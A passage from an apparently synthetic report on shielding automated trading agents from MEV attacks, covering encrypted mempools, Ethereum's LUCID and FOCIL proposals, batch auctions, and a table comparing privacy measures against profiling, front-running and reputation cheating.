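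Encryption also has side effects. Passerat-Palmbach points out in *SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens* (2026) that current designs would shut down the auctions within each block that return money to users. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) warns that some attackers don't need to see a victim's order. For example, some profit by moving a price that determines what other traders owe, and encryption could help them by hiding the manipulation from traders who would otherwise correct the price.

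Ethereum is unlikely to get an encrypted pool soon. *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) proposed one called LUCID in March, but it is still a draft. A developers' planning note, *h is for hardness*, rejected LUCID as a main feature of Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027, because the design wasn't mature enough. LUCID also depends on FOCIL, a proposed feature that would let groups of validators require blocks to include certain transactions.

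Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that Ethereum developers agreed in early December to drop FOCIL from the Hegotá fork and focus on quantum-resistant signatures, though the decision still needed formal approval. The article is AI-generated and relies on another outlet's story.

### Batch auctions

A batch auction collects orders for a short time and fills them all at the same price, so an attacker can't get a better price by placing its order just ahead of the agent's in the same batch. Lin and colleagues cite research by Budish, Cramton and Shim showing that batches can remove the profit from being slightly faster than other traders. CoW Protocol, one of the organizations behind MEVBlocker, uses batch auctions for cryptocurrency trades, but traders have to wait for each batch to close.

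Batching trades doesn't stop an attacker who buys in one batch and sells in a later one. The bot on Base that seemed to predict its victims' trades always bought and sold in different blocks from theirs. Neither encrypting the orders nor giving everyone in a block the same price would have stopped it. Agents can make their timing and trade sizes less regular, but Heimbach and colleagues think consistently avoiding patterns is often impractical. They suggest fuller protection may require hiding more of what traders do on the blockchain.

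In the table below, "measured" means an entry rests on data from real or simulated markets or on actual investigations, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning or mathematical proof. A dash means the measure doesn't address the attack.

| Measure | Profiling from past deals | Attacks on pending orders | Cheating and escaping blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Protects a series of deals in progress, but not lasting habits (argued) | — | Gives cheats more time (argued) |
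| Summaries and noise | Hide single deals better than long-term patterns (argued) | — | Noise makes newcomers hard to judge (argued) |
| Logs for auditors only | Keep outsiders out, but not insiders (argued) | — | Help investigators afterward (measured) |
| New name for each deal | Works until other clues link the names (measured) | — | Makes it easy to start again (argued) |
| One name per owner and market | Prevents links between markets, but not within one (argued) | — | Prevents fresh starts if the registrar is honest (argued) |
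| Anonymous credentials | Hide the record if the questions are fixed (argued) | — | Work only if cheats can't drop bad entries or start a new tally (argued) |
| Private channels | Completed trades still reveal habits (measured) | Far fewer attacks, but some leaks (measured) | — |
| Encrypted pools | Completed trades still reveal habits (argued) | Prevent attacks that require reading the order (argued) | — |
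| Batch auctions | Completed trades still reveal habits (argued) | Prevent sandwiches within a batch, but not across batches (argued) | — |
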